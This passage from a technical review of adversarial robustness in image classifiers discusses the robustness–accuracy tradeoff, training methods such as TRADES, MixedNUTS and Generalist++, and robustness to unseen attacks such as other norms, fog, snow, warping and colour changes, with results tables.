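Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, attribute the loss of clean accuracy to the limited number of training examples. They show that adding correctly labelled examples can make a model worse even when a perfect model exists. For example, suppose the correct answer always equals an input u, and a second input v is irrelevant. The learner predicts a × u + b × v and chooses the smallest weights a and b that fit its data.

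With no informative examples, both weights are 0. If u has a variance of 1, the average squared error is 1. After one training example with u = 1, v = 1 and the correct answer 1, the smallest weights that fit are a = ½ and b = ½, which give u and v equal weight. If v has a variance of 9 in ordinary data, the average squared error rises to (1 + 9)/4 = 2.5. After a second example with u = 1, v = −1 and the correct answer 1, the only weights that fit both examples are a = 1 and b = 0, and the error falls to zero.

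Adversarial examples can act like the first of these additions. They force the network to fit unusual inputs, and with too few training pictures it may do so in a way that makes it less accurate on ordinary ones. Raghunathan and colleagues also found that the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrinks as the training set grows. Their remedy is to have an ordinary classifier label extra pictures and then use these in adversarial training.

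### What would tell the explanations apart

Under all three explanations, a larger radius should reduce clean accuracy more, so comparing results at different radii cannot distinguish between them. A better test would be to train ordinary and robust versions of one network on the same growing collection of new photographs. If Tsipras and colleagues' model describes real pictures, the loss of accuracy should level off above zero. If limited data is the cause, the loss should keep shrinking towards zero. If the training method is the cause, better methods should reduce the loss even without more photographs.

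The evidence from CIFAR-10 suggests that much of the loss is avoidable. Wang, Pang and colleagues raised both the clean and the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 by training it with 50 million generated images. Its gap in clean accuracy to Hou and Liu's ordinary network of the same size, which scored 95.37%, fell from about 13 points to about four. The improvement favours Yang and colleagues' explanation, because the generated images added no new information about the classes. But the images also gave the network more examples between the original ones, which it needs if Raghunathan and colleagues are right. The remaining four-point gap is hard to interpret, because the ordinary network was trained without generated images and might have improved with them.

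On ImageNet, adversarially trained models still have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones, even when trained with a billion web pictures. AdvXL's ViT-g/14 has 83.9% clean accuracy, while Liu and colleagues list 86.6% for an ordinarily trained ConvNeXt-L with a fifth as many weights and 14 million extra training pictures. Some loss may be unavoidable, but the difference could also arise because the adversarial training method is still far from its best.

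### Some classes lose much more than others

Average accuracy hides large differences between classes. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD. It had 93% clean accuracy and 67% robust accuracy at 8/255 on the class "automobile", but only 65% and 17% on "cat". Ordinarily trained classifiers are also less accurate on cats than on automobiles, but the gap is much smaller.

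Xu and colleagues explain this with an easy class and a hard class, whose members vary more. Suppose a classifier gives each picture a single score and separates the classes with a threshold. Scores in the easy class average −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and those in the hard class average +1 with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold that gives the fewest mistakes on unaltered pictures is −0.17. If an attacker can move every score by 0.5 towards the other class, the best threshold is +0.12. The table gives the error rates in per cent.

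| Threshold | Easy class, clean | Hard class, clean | Easy class, attacked | Hard class, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.17 | 4.9 | 12.1 | 25.5 | 25.1 |
| +0.12 | 1.3 | 18.9 | 10.8 | 35.2 |

Moving the threshold lowers the average error under attack from 25.3% to 23.0%, so adversarial training would make this change. The move raises accuracy on the easy class, even for unaltered pictures, but lowers accuracy on the hard class. Xu and colleagues reduced the imbalance by giving more weight, or a larger training radius, to the classes with the most errors. A developer who cares about a particular class should measure its accuracy separately, since an average loss of six points could include a much larger loss for that class.

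### TRADES and its weight β

TRADES, the training method used for many of the best CIFAR-10 models, lets the developer choose how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They divide mistakes under attack into pictures that the network already gets wrong and pictures that it gets right until someone alters them. The loss has a term for each:

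loss on the unaltered picture + β × (largest change in the network's output within the radius).

The second term measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the network gives the same probabilities before and after the attack. Because this term does not use the correct label, TRADES can also use unlabelled pictures.

Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.7 on the unaltered picture and 0.4 after the attack. The first term is −log 0.7 = 0.36 and the divergence is 0.18, so the total loss is 0.54 for β = 1 and 1.46 for β = 6. A network that always gives each class a probability of 0.5 has a first term of 0.69 and a divergence of zero, so its loss is 0.69 for any β. Raising β from 1 to 6 therefore shifts the lower loss from the informative but fragile network to the stable one, whose output does not depend on the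 picture.

When Zhang and colleagues trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, raising β from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92% and raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at about 8/255 from 49.14% to 56.61%. Mądry and colleagues' PGD training had given 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% under attack, so TRADES with β = 1 seemed better on both measures. But Rice and colleagues found that plain PGD training does about as well as TRADES when it stops at the right time.

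TRADES changes only the training and adds nothing to the finished network, so standard attacks can use the network's gradients directly and adaptive attacks have no special component to target. AutoAttack lowers the β = 6 model's robust accuracy to 53.08%, a moderate correction.

A small β in TRADES is a poor way to recover clean accuracy. Hou and Liu trained a ResNet-18 with a β of 0.2, and it had 91.49% clean accuracy but only 3.31% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Ordinary adversarial training at a smaller radius, 2/255, gave almost the same clean accuracy, 91.11%, and kept 28.68% accuracy under that attack.

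### Mixing a robust and an ordinary classifier

MixedNUTS, which Bai, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines two already trained networks, one robust and the other ordinary but more accurate. For each class, the mixture adds α times the robust network's probability to (1 − α) times the ordinary network's, where α is at least one half.

If the robust network's weight α is 0.6, the ordinary network can change a class's total by at most 0.4. Suppose the robust network gives "lion" 0.90 and "dog" 0.05 on an altered picture of a lion. Even if the attacker makes the ordinary network give "dog" a probability of 1, the totals are 0.54 for "lion" and 0.43 for "dog", so the answer stays correct. On an unaltered picture, the robust network may give "lion" only 0.40 and "dog" 0.45. If the ordinary network gives them 0.98 and 0.01, the totals are 0.63 and 0.27, and the mixture corrects the mistake.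 In general, the ordinary network can never overturn the robust network's answer if that answer's probability is more than (1 − α)/α above that of every other class.

This works because robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. MixedNUTS strengthens this tendency by applying a non-linear function to the robust network's scores before mixing. The function widens the top score's lead over the others when that lead is large and narrows it when it is small. Bai and colleagues chose the function's three settings by a search, so neither network needs further training.

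The table compares the clean and robust accuracy (in per cent) of each mixture with that of its robust network alone. Robust accuracy is measured against perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Robust network alone | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.27 / 71.07 | 95.19 / 69.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22 / 42.67 | 83.08 / 41.80 |
| ImageNet | 78.92 / 59.56 | 81.48 / 58.50 |

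On ImageNet, the mixture's clean accuracy is 2.6 points higher than that of its robust network, the ARES Swin-L, and its robust accuracy is about one point lower. The trade-off is best on CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy rises by 7.9 points and robust accuracy falls by 0.9.

Bai and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which matter here because the added function can flatten gradients. They measured the mixtures' robust accuracies with a version of AutoAttack adapted to the mixtures, which was at most 0.4 points more successful than the standard version. This makes the results more trustworthy than standard AutoAttack scores alone would be.

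A mixture is still a single classifier in that it turns a picture into a label. The gain on CIFAR-100 therefore shows that the robust network lost more clean accuracy than its robustness required. However, the mixture has to run every picture through two networks. Some of the gain also comes from extra data, because the ordinary network for CIFAR had also trained on ImageNet-21K.

### Generalist++

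*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) also trains two networks, but the developer keeps only a third network that combines their weights. The first two share a design, but one trains on unaltered pictures and the other on adversarial examples, each with its own learning rate. After every update, the method mixes their weights and moves the third network's weights 0.1% of the way towards the mixture. The first two networks train separately for the first 75 of 120 epochs, then periodically restart from the third network's weights.

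The restarts matter because averaging two good networks can produce a bad one. If a network has a single weight w and a loss of (w² − 1)², then w = 1 and w = −1 both have zero loss, but their average, w = 0, has a loss of 1. Restarting from the same point keeps the two networks close enough for averaging to be useful. Wang, Mo and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the averaged network's error, but the proof assumes a convex loss, which deep networks do not have.

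The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, in per cent. "Both losses" means a single network trained on the average of the ordinary and adversarial losses.

| Dataset and network | PGD training | Both losses | TRADES, β = 1 | Generalist++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.32 / 44.37 | 87.34 / 40.06 | 87.88 / 40.32 | 89.09 / 46.07 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | 87.32 / 46.11 | 89.27 / 44.81 | 87.20 / 49.81 | 91.03 / 52.91 |
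| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 60.10 / 23.87 | 60.87 / 19.17 | 60.18 / 23.22 | 62.97 / 23.96 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-32-10 | 57.74 / 25.64 | 63.75 / 22.98 | 61.47 / 21.63 | 66.66 / 26.86 |

Generalist++ has the highest clean and robust accuracy in every row. Training one network on both losses raises clean accuracy but lowers robust accuracy each time, so separate training seems to help. The extra computation is small on CIFAR. With a ten-step attack, PGD training needs 11 gradient passes per update, and training the ordinary network adds one more.

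Some of the gain may come from weak baselines. On CIFAR-100, PGD training gave the larger network lower clean accuracy than the smaller one, which suggests overfitting and inflates the 8.9-point gain over that baseline. The gains were much smaller on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 improved by 1.5 points in clean accuracy and 0.9 in robust accuracy, and a wider ResNet improved by 0.5 in clean accuracy and 1.5 in robust accuracy. Wang, Mo and colleagues also doubled the number of epochs for ImageNet, which may account for part of the gains there.

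The evaluation used PGD and AutoAttack rather than an attack designed for the method. The lack of such an attack is less of a concern than it would be for MixedNUTS, because the finished model is an ordinary network with no added component that could hide its gradients.

### One network for a range of radii

Hou and Liu tried to avoid choosing a single training radius. Their Threat Conditional Network takes an assumed attack strength, ε, as input along with each picture. A small added network converts ε into a scale and a shift for each internal channel, so the value h in a channel becomes (1 + Γ(ε)) × h + B(ε). The rest of the network is the same for every ε. The addition increases the number of weights in a ResNet-18 by 4.6%.

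Each training example comes with a perturbation radius ε drawn from 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The network therefore learns to use fragile features when ε is 0 and to suppress them when ε is large. The most common radius is 0, which leaves the picture unaltered and made up three sevenths of the draws in the main CIFAR-10 run with a ResNet-18.

The results look excellent when the network always receives the true radius. The table gives the ResNet-18's accuracies in per cent, with both attacks at 8/255.

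| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius, 4/255 | 88.51 | 36.57 | 26.78 |
| Fixed radius, 8/255 | 84.07 | 43.10 | 31.29 |
| Conditional, given the true radius | 93.85 | 45.16 | 25.28 |
| Conditional, always given 8/255 | 87.44 | 45.16 | 25.28 |

In practice, a classifier receives no information about whether a picture has been altered. If the network is always set for unaltered pictures, its accuracy under PGD at 8/255 drops to 11.68%. If it is always set for an attack at 8/255, its clean accuracy is 87.44%, so most of the apparent gain disappears. Hou and Liu acknowledge that their method needs to know the threat level, and suggest that a detector might supply it. An attacker could then try to fool the detector as well, but Hou and Liu did not test this adaptive attack.

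The remaining advantage depends on the weaker attack. Hou and Liu's AutoAttack results contradict their claim that their network matches or beats the best fixed-radius model at every radius and under every attack. At 8/255, the conditional ResNet-18 scores 25.28% under AutoAttack, six points less than the model trained at that radius. When it is always set to 8/255, it does worse on both clean images and AutoAttack than a model given ordinary adversarial training at 4/255. The conditional WideResNet-28-10 scores 24.47% under AutoAttack, compared with 37.51% for the fixed-radius model.

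The conditional ResNet-18 scores about 20 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, while the fixed-radius model scores only 12 points lower, so the conditional network may have gradients that make PGD less effective. The fixed-radius baseline is also weak. Wang, Mo and colleagues got 44.37% under AutoAttack from PGD training of a ResNet-18, 13 points more than Hou and Liu's baseline. Choosing one suitable training radius remains the better-supported option until someone tests the conditional network against stronger baselines and without giving it the radius.

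## Robustness to other norms, warping, weather effects and colour changes

The robust Swin and ConvNeXt models were trained only against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255. A real attacker could instead change a few pixels a lot, warp the image, add fog or snow, or shift its colours. Robustness to these unseen attacks is a by-product of training. Geometry explains part of the robustness to other norms, but robustness to warping, weather and colour changes has only been studied in experiments, whose results depend heavily on how large a change the attacker may make.

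### Why ℓ∞ training misses concentrated changes

If every colour value in a picture changes by 4/255, the change is about three times the usual ℓ2 limit and about 31 times the usual ℓ1 limit. ℓ∞ training therefore includes spread-out changes larger than an ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacker is allowed to make.

The set of changes used in training does not include changes concentrated in a few values, such as the four full-range changes that the ℓ2 limit allows or the 75 that the ℓ1 limit allows. An ℓ2 attacker can exceed 4/255 in at most (2 ÷ (4/255))² = 16,256 values, or 11% of the picture, and an ℓ1 attacker in at most 75 ÷ (4/255) = 4,781 values, or 3%. If either attacker spreads the budget evenly across the picture, the result lies well inside the set of changes used in training.

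ℓ∞ training could even make concentrated attacks more effective, as Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model shows. There, an ℓ∞ attacker's shift depends on the sum of the absolute weights. For an ℓ2 attacker the shift is ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and for an ℓ1 attacker it is at most ε times the largest absolute weight. The table compares a classifier that uses every colour value a little with one that relies on only 75 of them.

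| Attack | 150,528 weights of 0.01 | 75 weights of 0.5, the rest zero |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 23.6 | 0.6 |
| ℓ2, 2 | 7.8 | 8.7 |
| ℓ1, 75 | 0.75 | up to 37.5 |

ℓ∞ training penalises the sum of the absolute weights, so it favours the second classifier. Moving from the first to the second makes the ℓ∞ attack 40 times weaker, but makes the ℓ2 attack slightly stronger and the ℓ1 attack up to 50 times stronger. Deep networks are not linear, and training does not push them to this extreme. The example does suggest that ℓ1 attacks should be the hardest of the three for an ℓ∞-trained network to resist.

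### ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks on ImageNet models

Singh and colleagues ran AutoAttack under all three norms on models trained only against ℓ∞. The table shows the models' percentage accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet pictures. The first two models come from one study that used the same recipe for both. "ARES" marks the ARES-Bench recipe, and the other models are Singh and colleagues' own.

| Model | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 2 | ℓ1, 75 |
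|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 35.54 | 18.16 | 3.90 |
| ViT-S | 36.56 | 41.40 | 21.82 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 48.60 | 38.02 | 14.88 |
| ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem | 49.46 | 48.42 | 24.52 |
| ViT-S | 44.04 | 37.52 | 15.12 |
| ViT-S + ConvStem | 48.08 | 50.40 | 26.68 |
| ConvNeXt-B (ARES) | 55.82 | 44.68 | 21.23 |
| Swin-B (ARES) | 56.16 | 47.86 | 23.91 |
| ConvNeXt-B + ConvStem | 56.14 | 49.12 | 23.34 |
| ViT-B + ConvStem | 54.66 | 56.30 | 32.06 |

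Every model is least accurate under ℓ1, as the linear example suggests. Accuracy under ℓ∞ is a poor predictor of accuracy under the two unseen norms, ℓ2 and ℓ1. ResNet-50 and the first ViT-S are only one point apart under ℓ∞, but the ViT-S leads by 23 points under ℓ2 and 18 under ℓ1. Among the four large models, ViT-B has the lowest accuracy under ℓ∞ and by far the highest under ℓ2 and ℓ1.

The ConvStem, which replaces separate patches with small overlapping convolutions, raised ConvNeXt-T's ℓ∞ accuracy by less than one point, but its ℓ2 accuracy by 10.4 points and its ℓ1 accuracy by 9.6. The gains were smaller in larger networks. After 50 epochs of adversarial training, the stem raised ConvNeXt-B's ℓ2 accuracy by 1.5 points and its ℓ1 accuracy by 1.1. In a ViT-B also trained for 50 epochs, it raised ℓ2 accuracy from 52.14% to 54.38% but lowered ℓ1 accuracy from 33.12% to 31.20%.

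Singh and colleagues leave open why the stem helps. They compared several designs for ConvNeXt-T, each trained for 50 epochs.

| First stage of ConvNeXt-T | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate 4 × 4 patches | 46.5 | 38.1 | 14.9 |
| One layer, overlapping windows 7 pixels wide | 46.6 | 38.4 | 17.6 |
| Two layers, windows 7 then 3 wide | 47.6 | 38.8 | 18.7 |
| Two layers, windows 5 then 3 wide | 47.4 | 44.2 | 21.2 |
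| Two layers, windows 3 then 3 wide | 46.2 | 47.8 | 27.7 |

Overlap alone can't be the reason, because the wide overlapping windows barely improved ℓ2 accuracy. Narrow windows seem a better explanation, but two results count against it. The last two designs performed almost identically when Singh and colleagues gave each of them ordinary training before the adversarial training. In ViT-S, a stem with two layers of 7-pixel windows reached 32.3% accuracy under ℓ1, compared with 27.0% for a stem with four layers of 3-pixel windows. The effect still seems to be general. When Singh and colleagues replaced the convolutional stem of InternImage, another recent network, with separate patches, ℓ∞ accuracy stayed the same but ℓ2 and ℓ1 accuracy fell.

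The training recipe can also improve robustness to one norm while reducing robustness to others. Heavy augmentation raised the ℓ∞ accuracy of a ConvNeXt-T with a patch stem by 4.9 points, but lowered its ℓ2 accuracy by 4.3 and its ℓ1 accuracy by 4.0. With a ConvStem, the same augmentation raised all three by about five points. A developer who tunes a recipe on ℓ∞ attacks alone would see nearly the same gain with either stem and miss the ℓ2 and ℓ1 losses with the patch stem.

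These results compare the models with each other but do not measure how much robustness they lack. ViT-B is more accurate under ℓ2 than under ℓ∞, but the three limits are not equally strict, so this does not mean that its robustness carried over completely. Measuring the shortfall would require a model trained directly against ℓ2, and Singh and colleagues trained none.

### Fine-tuning on small datasets

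*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) examines the same question for developers who have few training pictures and so start from a published network. The researchers fine-tuned 40 pre-trained networks of 5 to 90 million weights, each with ordinary adversarial training and with TRADES, always against ten-step ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255. They used six small datasets, including aircraft, flowers, cars and satellite images. They tested each model on unaltered pictures, against AutoAttack under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 at the usual limits, and on random, non-adversarial corruptions such as noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression.

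When the researchers updated all the weights for 50 epochs, convolutional networks did best on every dataset. The highest-scoring model overall was a ConvNeXt-B with ordinary pre-training on the much larger ImageNet-22k, followed by fine-tuning with TRADES. Its accuracy averaged 66% over the six datasets and five conditions (a total of 19.79 out of a possible 30). On two datasets, the best model stayed above 80% in all five conditions.

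Networks adversarially pre-trained on ImageNet took the top three places both when fine-tuning lasted only five epochs and when it updated only the final layer. With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, however, the best of them came ninth. Robust pre-training therefore seems mainly to reduce the computation needed for fine-tuning.

The success of convolutional networks in this study seems to conflict with Singh and colleagues' results, in which ViTs resisted the unseen norms best. Part of the difference comes from the study's scoring, because two of its five conditions, unaltered pictures and ℓ∞ attacks, test what the models were trained for, and ConvNeXt has little or no disadvantage there. The study also used much smaller datasets, and TRADES helped convolutional networks more than attention-based ones. Its ranking is useful for choosing a model that does well on average, but it doesn't show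 that the robustness of convolutional networks transfers better to conditions they weren't trained for.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* also measures how similarly the models rank under the five conditions. For each dataset, the researchers averaged the absolute values of the rank correlations between every pair of conditions. The average was 0.80 across all models and datasets, with 0.85 for large networks, 0.68 for medium ones and 0.61 for small ones. Models that do well in one condition therefore usually do well in the others, especially if they are large. But taking absolute values counts a strong negative correlation as agreement, so these averages may overstate how well results in one condition predict results in another.

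### Attacks that change weather, shape or colour

The random snow and noise in that study test how well a network handles bad conditions, but not how well it resists an attacker. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, turned several such effects into attacks. Each attack generates an effect from adjustable settings and uses the gradient of the loss with respect to those settings to change them step by step to make the network misclassify the image. A budget ε limits the strength of the effect.

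The fog attack uses the diamond-square algorithm, a standard way to draw clouds. The algorithm starts with a coarse grid and repeatedly fills in the points between existing ones, giving each new point the average of its neighbours plus an offset. In ordinary simulated fog the offsets are random, but the attack optimises the algorithm's parameters so that the cloud hides what the network relies on.

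The snow attack places flakes at random, and the attacker optimises their brightness and direction. Kang and colleagues found that the optimised flakes were fainter than those in heavy random snow but fooled the network more often.

The Gabor attack covers the picture with a texture made of many small patches of parallel stripes that fade out at the edges. The attacker controls properties such as the stripes' direction. Of the three effects, this one looks least like anything in an ordinary photograph.

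StAdv warps the picture by giving every pixel a small displacement. Each pixel takes its new colour from the displaced position in the original, blending nearby pixels when that position falls between them. A displacement of half a pixel changes nothing on a plain wall where both neighbours have the value 100. At an edge between a pixel of 20 and one of 220, the new value is 120, which is 100 away from either. A warp that people hardly notice can therefore change pixels at sharp edges by 25 times the ℓ∞ limit. Kang and colleagues' version, Elastic, also smooths the displacements so that neighbouring pixels move together.

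PerC-AL searches for a colour change that fools the network but is small on a scale meant to match human vision. People notice some colour changes much less than others, so the attack can change the pixel values a lot with little visible effect.

### How well ℓ∞ training protects against them

Liu, Wei and colleagues ran these attacks as baselines in *Instruct2Attack*, with full access to each undefended and adversarially trained network. The adversarially trained models again come from ARES and, for ResNet-50, from Salman and colleagues. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent before and after adversarial training.

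| Attack | Swin-L | ConvNeXt-B | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.06 → 78.92 | 83.36 → 76.02 | 76.52 → 64.02 |
| AutoAttack, ℓ∞ | 0.00 → 59.56 | 0.00 → 55.82 | 0.00 → 34.96 |
| Fog | 6.92 → 60.82 | 11.16 → 59.41 | 6.76 → 36.22 |
| Gabor | 0.78 → 61.60 | 0.14 → 58.06 | 0.04 → 41.44 |
| Snow | 8.72 → 62.34 | 6.86 → 59.36 | 1.12 → 40.36 |
| StAdv (warping) | 2.96 → 51.62 | 0.70 → 47.56 | 0.00 → 36.56 |

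Adversarial training greatly improved accuracy under all four attacks, although the models had never trained on fog, Gabor noise, snow or warping. Swin-L gained 49 to 61 points. All three robust models did slightly better under fog, snow and Gabor noise than under AutoAttack with the norm used in their training. Warping was more damaging to the two larger models, and lowered Swin-L's accuracy to eight points below its AutoAttack score. This is plausible because a warp changes pixels at edges by far more than 4/255.

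The table's results depend on the attack budgets, which were small. Liu, Wei and colleagues set ε to 128 for fog, 0.0625 for snow, 12.5 for Gabor and 0.005 for StAdv. Kang and colleagues trained networks directly against the first three with ε as high as 8,192, 8 and 1,600, which is 64 times as large for fog and 128 times as large for snow and Gabor. The two groups probably used the same scale, because Liu, Wei and colleagues' step size of 0.002236 is the value that Kang and colleagues' rule, √(0.001/steps), gives for 200 steps.

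Kang and colleagues report that at ε = 6.25, a small budget for Gabor noise, a network trained against that noise is within about three points of an undefended network's accuracy on unaltered pictures. Liu, Wei and colleagues tested at twice that value, and Kang and colleagues considered values up to 3,200. The results in the table are therefore good evidence of robustness to faint versions of these effects, which are enough to ruin an undefended network's accuracy, but they don't show how well the trained networks handle strong versions, such as thick fog.

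Testing with only a small attack budget can also reverse the conclusion about a defence. Kang and colleagues ran increasingly strong Elastic attacks on a ResNet-50 trained against large ℓ2 changes. The network seemed well protected against small attacks but lost most of that protection against large ones.

Misleading gradients are unlikely to explain the protection against warping. Liu, Wei and colleagues also made warped pictures on one network and tested the others on them, which requires no gradients from the target. Undefended networks averaged 54.71% accuracy on these transferred warps, about 25 points below their average on unaltered pictures. Adversarially trained networks averaged 60.75% on warps made on other adversarially trained networks, a loss of about ten points.

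Models that score better under AutoAttack usually also score better under fog and the other effects, but there are large exceptions, even within one architecture. Liu, Wei and colleagues tested two other robust ResNet-50s, one from Wong and colleagues, trained on one-step attacks, and one from a 2019 study by Engstrom and colleagues. The two models score 26.24% and 29.22% under AutoAttack but 19.54% and 37.30% under fog, so the gap grows from three points to almost 18. Engstrom and colleagues' model even does slightly better under fog than Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50, which beats it by nearly six points under AutoAttack.

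### The colour attack that seems to favour undefended networks

The results are very different under the PerC-AL attack. The undefended ResNet-50 scores 72.34%, only four points below its clean accuracy, while the adversarially trained one scores 18.68%. For ConvNeXt, the adversarially trained model scores higher than the undefended one. The figures below, also from Liu, Wei and colleagues, are accuracies in per cent.

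| Network | Undefended | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 56.16 | 9.92 |
| ResNet-50 | 72.34 | 18.68 |
| Swin-B | 51.02 | 41.06 |
| Swin-L | 57.62 | 62.56 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 19.94 | 74.66 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 16.08 | 77.02 |

Undefended ResNets have high accuracy under PerC-AL because the attack fails to find changes that would fool them, not because they resist colour changes. PGD fools the undefended ResNet-50 on every picture without moving any colour value by more than 4/255, and changes that small are hard to see under any measure. PerC-AL can make larger changes, yet it fails on most pictures. Liu, Wei and colleagues themselves describe PerC-AL as relatively weak.

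The low figures are more informative, because a successful attack shows a real weakness. The other two robust ResNet-50s also did badly, with 20.96% and 13.74%, so the problem isn't limited to one training run. The reported settings include step sizes and a maximum of 1,000 iterations but no limit on the total colour change, so it's unclear whether the robust ResNets fail on subtle tints or only on obvious ones.

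The robust ConvNeXt-L loses just one point under PerC-AL. It might be robust to colour changes, or the attack might have failed, as it did on the undefended ResNet-50. Liu, Wei and colleagues used the same attack settings for all networks, although networks differ in the scale of their class scores and gradients. A fairer test would tune the attack for each network and report accuracy at several fixed colour distances. Until someone runs such a test, we can conclude little from these results about whether adversarial training helps or harms robustness to colour changes.

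### ImageNet-UA

A test with many attacks and several sizes of each avoids some of these problems. Kang and colleagues built one in 2019 called ImageNet-UA, for "unforeseen adversaries". That version has six attacks: ℓ1, Elastic, fog, snow, Gabor, and JPEG, which alters the frequency components that the JPEG format uses to store a picture. Developers may train against ℓ∞, ℓ2 or anything else outside the list. The pictures come from 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which makes it practical to train many networks.

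Each attack runs at six sizes. At the smallest, a network trained against that attack loses almost no accuracy. At the largest, even such a network falls below 25%, or the pictures start to confuse people. The score for one attack is

100 × (sum of the model's six accuracies) / (sum of the best six accuracies from training on that attack).

A model with accuracies of 70, 60, 45, 25, 8 and 2% at six increasing attack sizes has a sum of 210. If networks trained on the attack reach 84, 82, 78, 71, 60 and 45%, their sum is 420 and the model scores 100 × 210/420 = 50. Comparing the model with these networks shows how much robustness it lacks, which its raw accuracies cannot do. A model can get a middling score like this with good accuracy at small sizes and almost none at large ones. The overall score is the average over the six attacks.

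Kang and colleagues trained ResNet-50s against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks at various radii. They measured the radii on the 0–255 pixel scale, so an ℓ2 radius of 600 corresponds to about 2.4 on a 0–1 scale. During training, they chose the size of each attack at random between zero and the radius.

| Training | Clean (%) | ℓ∞ score | ℓ2 score | Six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
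| ℓ∞, radius 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| ℓ∞, radius 2 | 85.5 | 59.8 | 64.4 | 36.9 |
| ℓ∞, radius 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, radius 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, radius 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, radius 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, radius 600 | 84.7 | 61.9 | 71.6 | 40.0 |
| ℓ2, radius 1,200 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| ℓ2, radius 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
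| ℓ2, radius 4,800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

Training at ℓ∞ radius 4 triples the score on unseen attacks, from 14.0 to 42.3, and lowers clean accuracy by 2.8 points. Increasing the radius from 4 to 16 raises the ℓ∞ score by another 17 points but lowers the unseen score by almost 5. Kang and colleagues conclude that, at the larger radius, fitting ℓ∞ changes makes the network less robust to others. The falling ℓ2 score supports this, and we would expect it from the linear example if stronger ℓ∞ training makes a network rely on fewer values. The common ImageNet radius, 4/255, is close to the best choice for unseen attacks, although developers chose it for other reasons.

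Across the table's six ℓ∞-trained networks, the ℓ∞ score has a correlation of only 0.34 with the score on unseen attacks. Adding the undefended network raises the correlation to 0.83. An ℓ∞ test therefore separates defended networks from undefended ones but ranks the defended ones poorly. The ℓ2 score predicts robustness to unseen attacks much better, with a correlation of 0.91 over the same six networks. These figures come from very few models of a single architecture, and two of the six "unseen" attacks, ℓ1 and JPEG, are closely related to norms. Even so, a developer who can run only one additional test could reasonably choose ℓ2.

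Training on ℓ2 also gave better protection than training on ℓ∞. The best ℓ2-trained network scored 50.7 on the unseen attacks, against 42.3 for the best ℓ∞-trained one, but it lost more accuracy on unaltered pictures. A fairer comparison is between the network trained on ℓ2 at radius 1,200 and the one trained on ℓ∞ at radius 4. Their ℓ∞ scores are almost the same, and the ℓ2-trained network is only 1.6 points less accurate on unaltered pictures, but it scores 4.5 points higher on the unseen attacks. ℓ2 training improved robustness to Elastic, Snow and Gabor, which have little in common with small ℓ2 changes, but it helped much less against Fog.

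The weak result for fog seems to contradict Liu, Wei and colleagues, who found that adversarial training raised Swin-L's accuracy under fog by 54 points. The most likely reason for the difference is the size of the attack. ImageNet-UA averages over a range of sizes, including some at which even fog-trained networks fail, while Liu, Wei and colleagues used one small size. Thin fog lowers contrast and adds a faint pattern of the kind an ℓ∞-trained network has learned to ignore. Thick fog hides parts of the object, and training on small changes doesn't teach a network to recognise the hidden parts. The networks also differ, since Swin-L is much larger and more robust than a ResNet-50 from 2019, and nobody has tested both on the same range of fog.

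Training without adversarial examples can also give some protection. Kang and colleagues tested networks trained this way on all of ImageNet, counting only their scores for the 100 classes. A ResNet-50 scored 13.2 on the unseen attacks. With AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image transformations, it scored 23.2, and its clean accuracy rose from 94.2% to 95.1%. Training on about a billion pictures helped less, raising the score of the larger ResNeXt-101 from 13.4 to 19.0. AugMix gives much less protection than adversarial training, but adversarial training lowers clean accuracy.

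## Attacks steered by text prompts

The robust Swin-L still classifies more than half of the pictures correctly under small fog, snow and warping attacks. Each of those attacks produces one effect that someone had to program, whereas image-editing models can attempt almost any change described in words, such as turning day into night. In November 2023, Liu, Wei and colleagues used such a model to build an attack, Instruct2Attack, which left the same Swin-L with 4.98% accuracy, compared with 59.56% under AutoAttack. The text itself explains little of this drop, which comes mostly from the search for an edit that fools the classifier and from the size of the changes that the attack may make.

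### How an instruction becomes an attack

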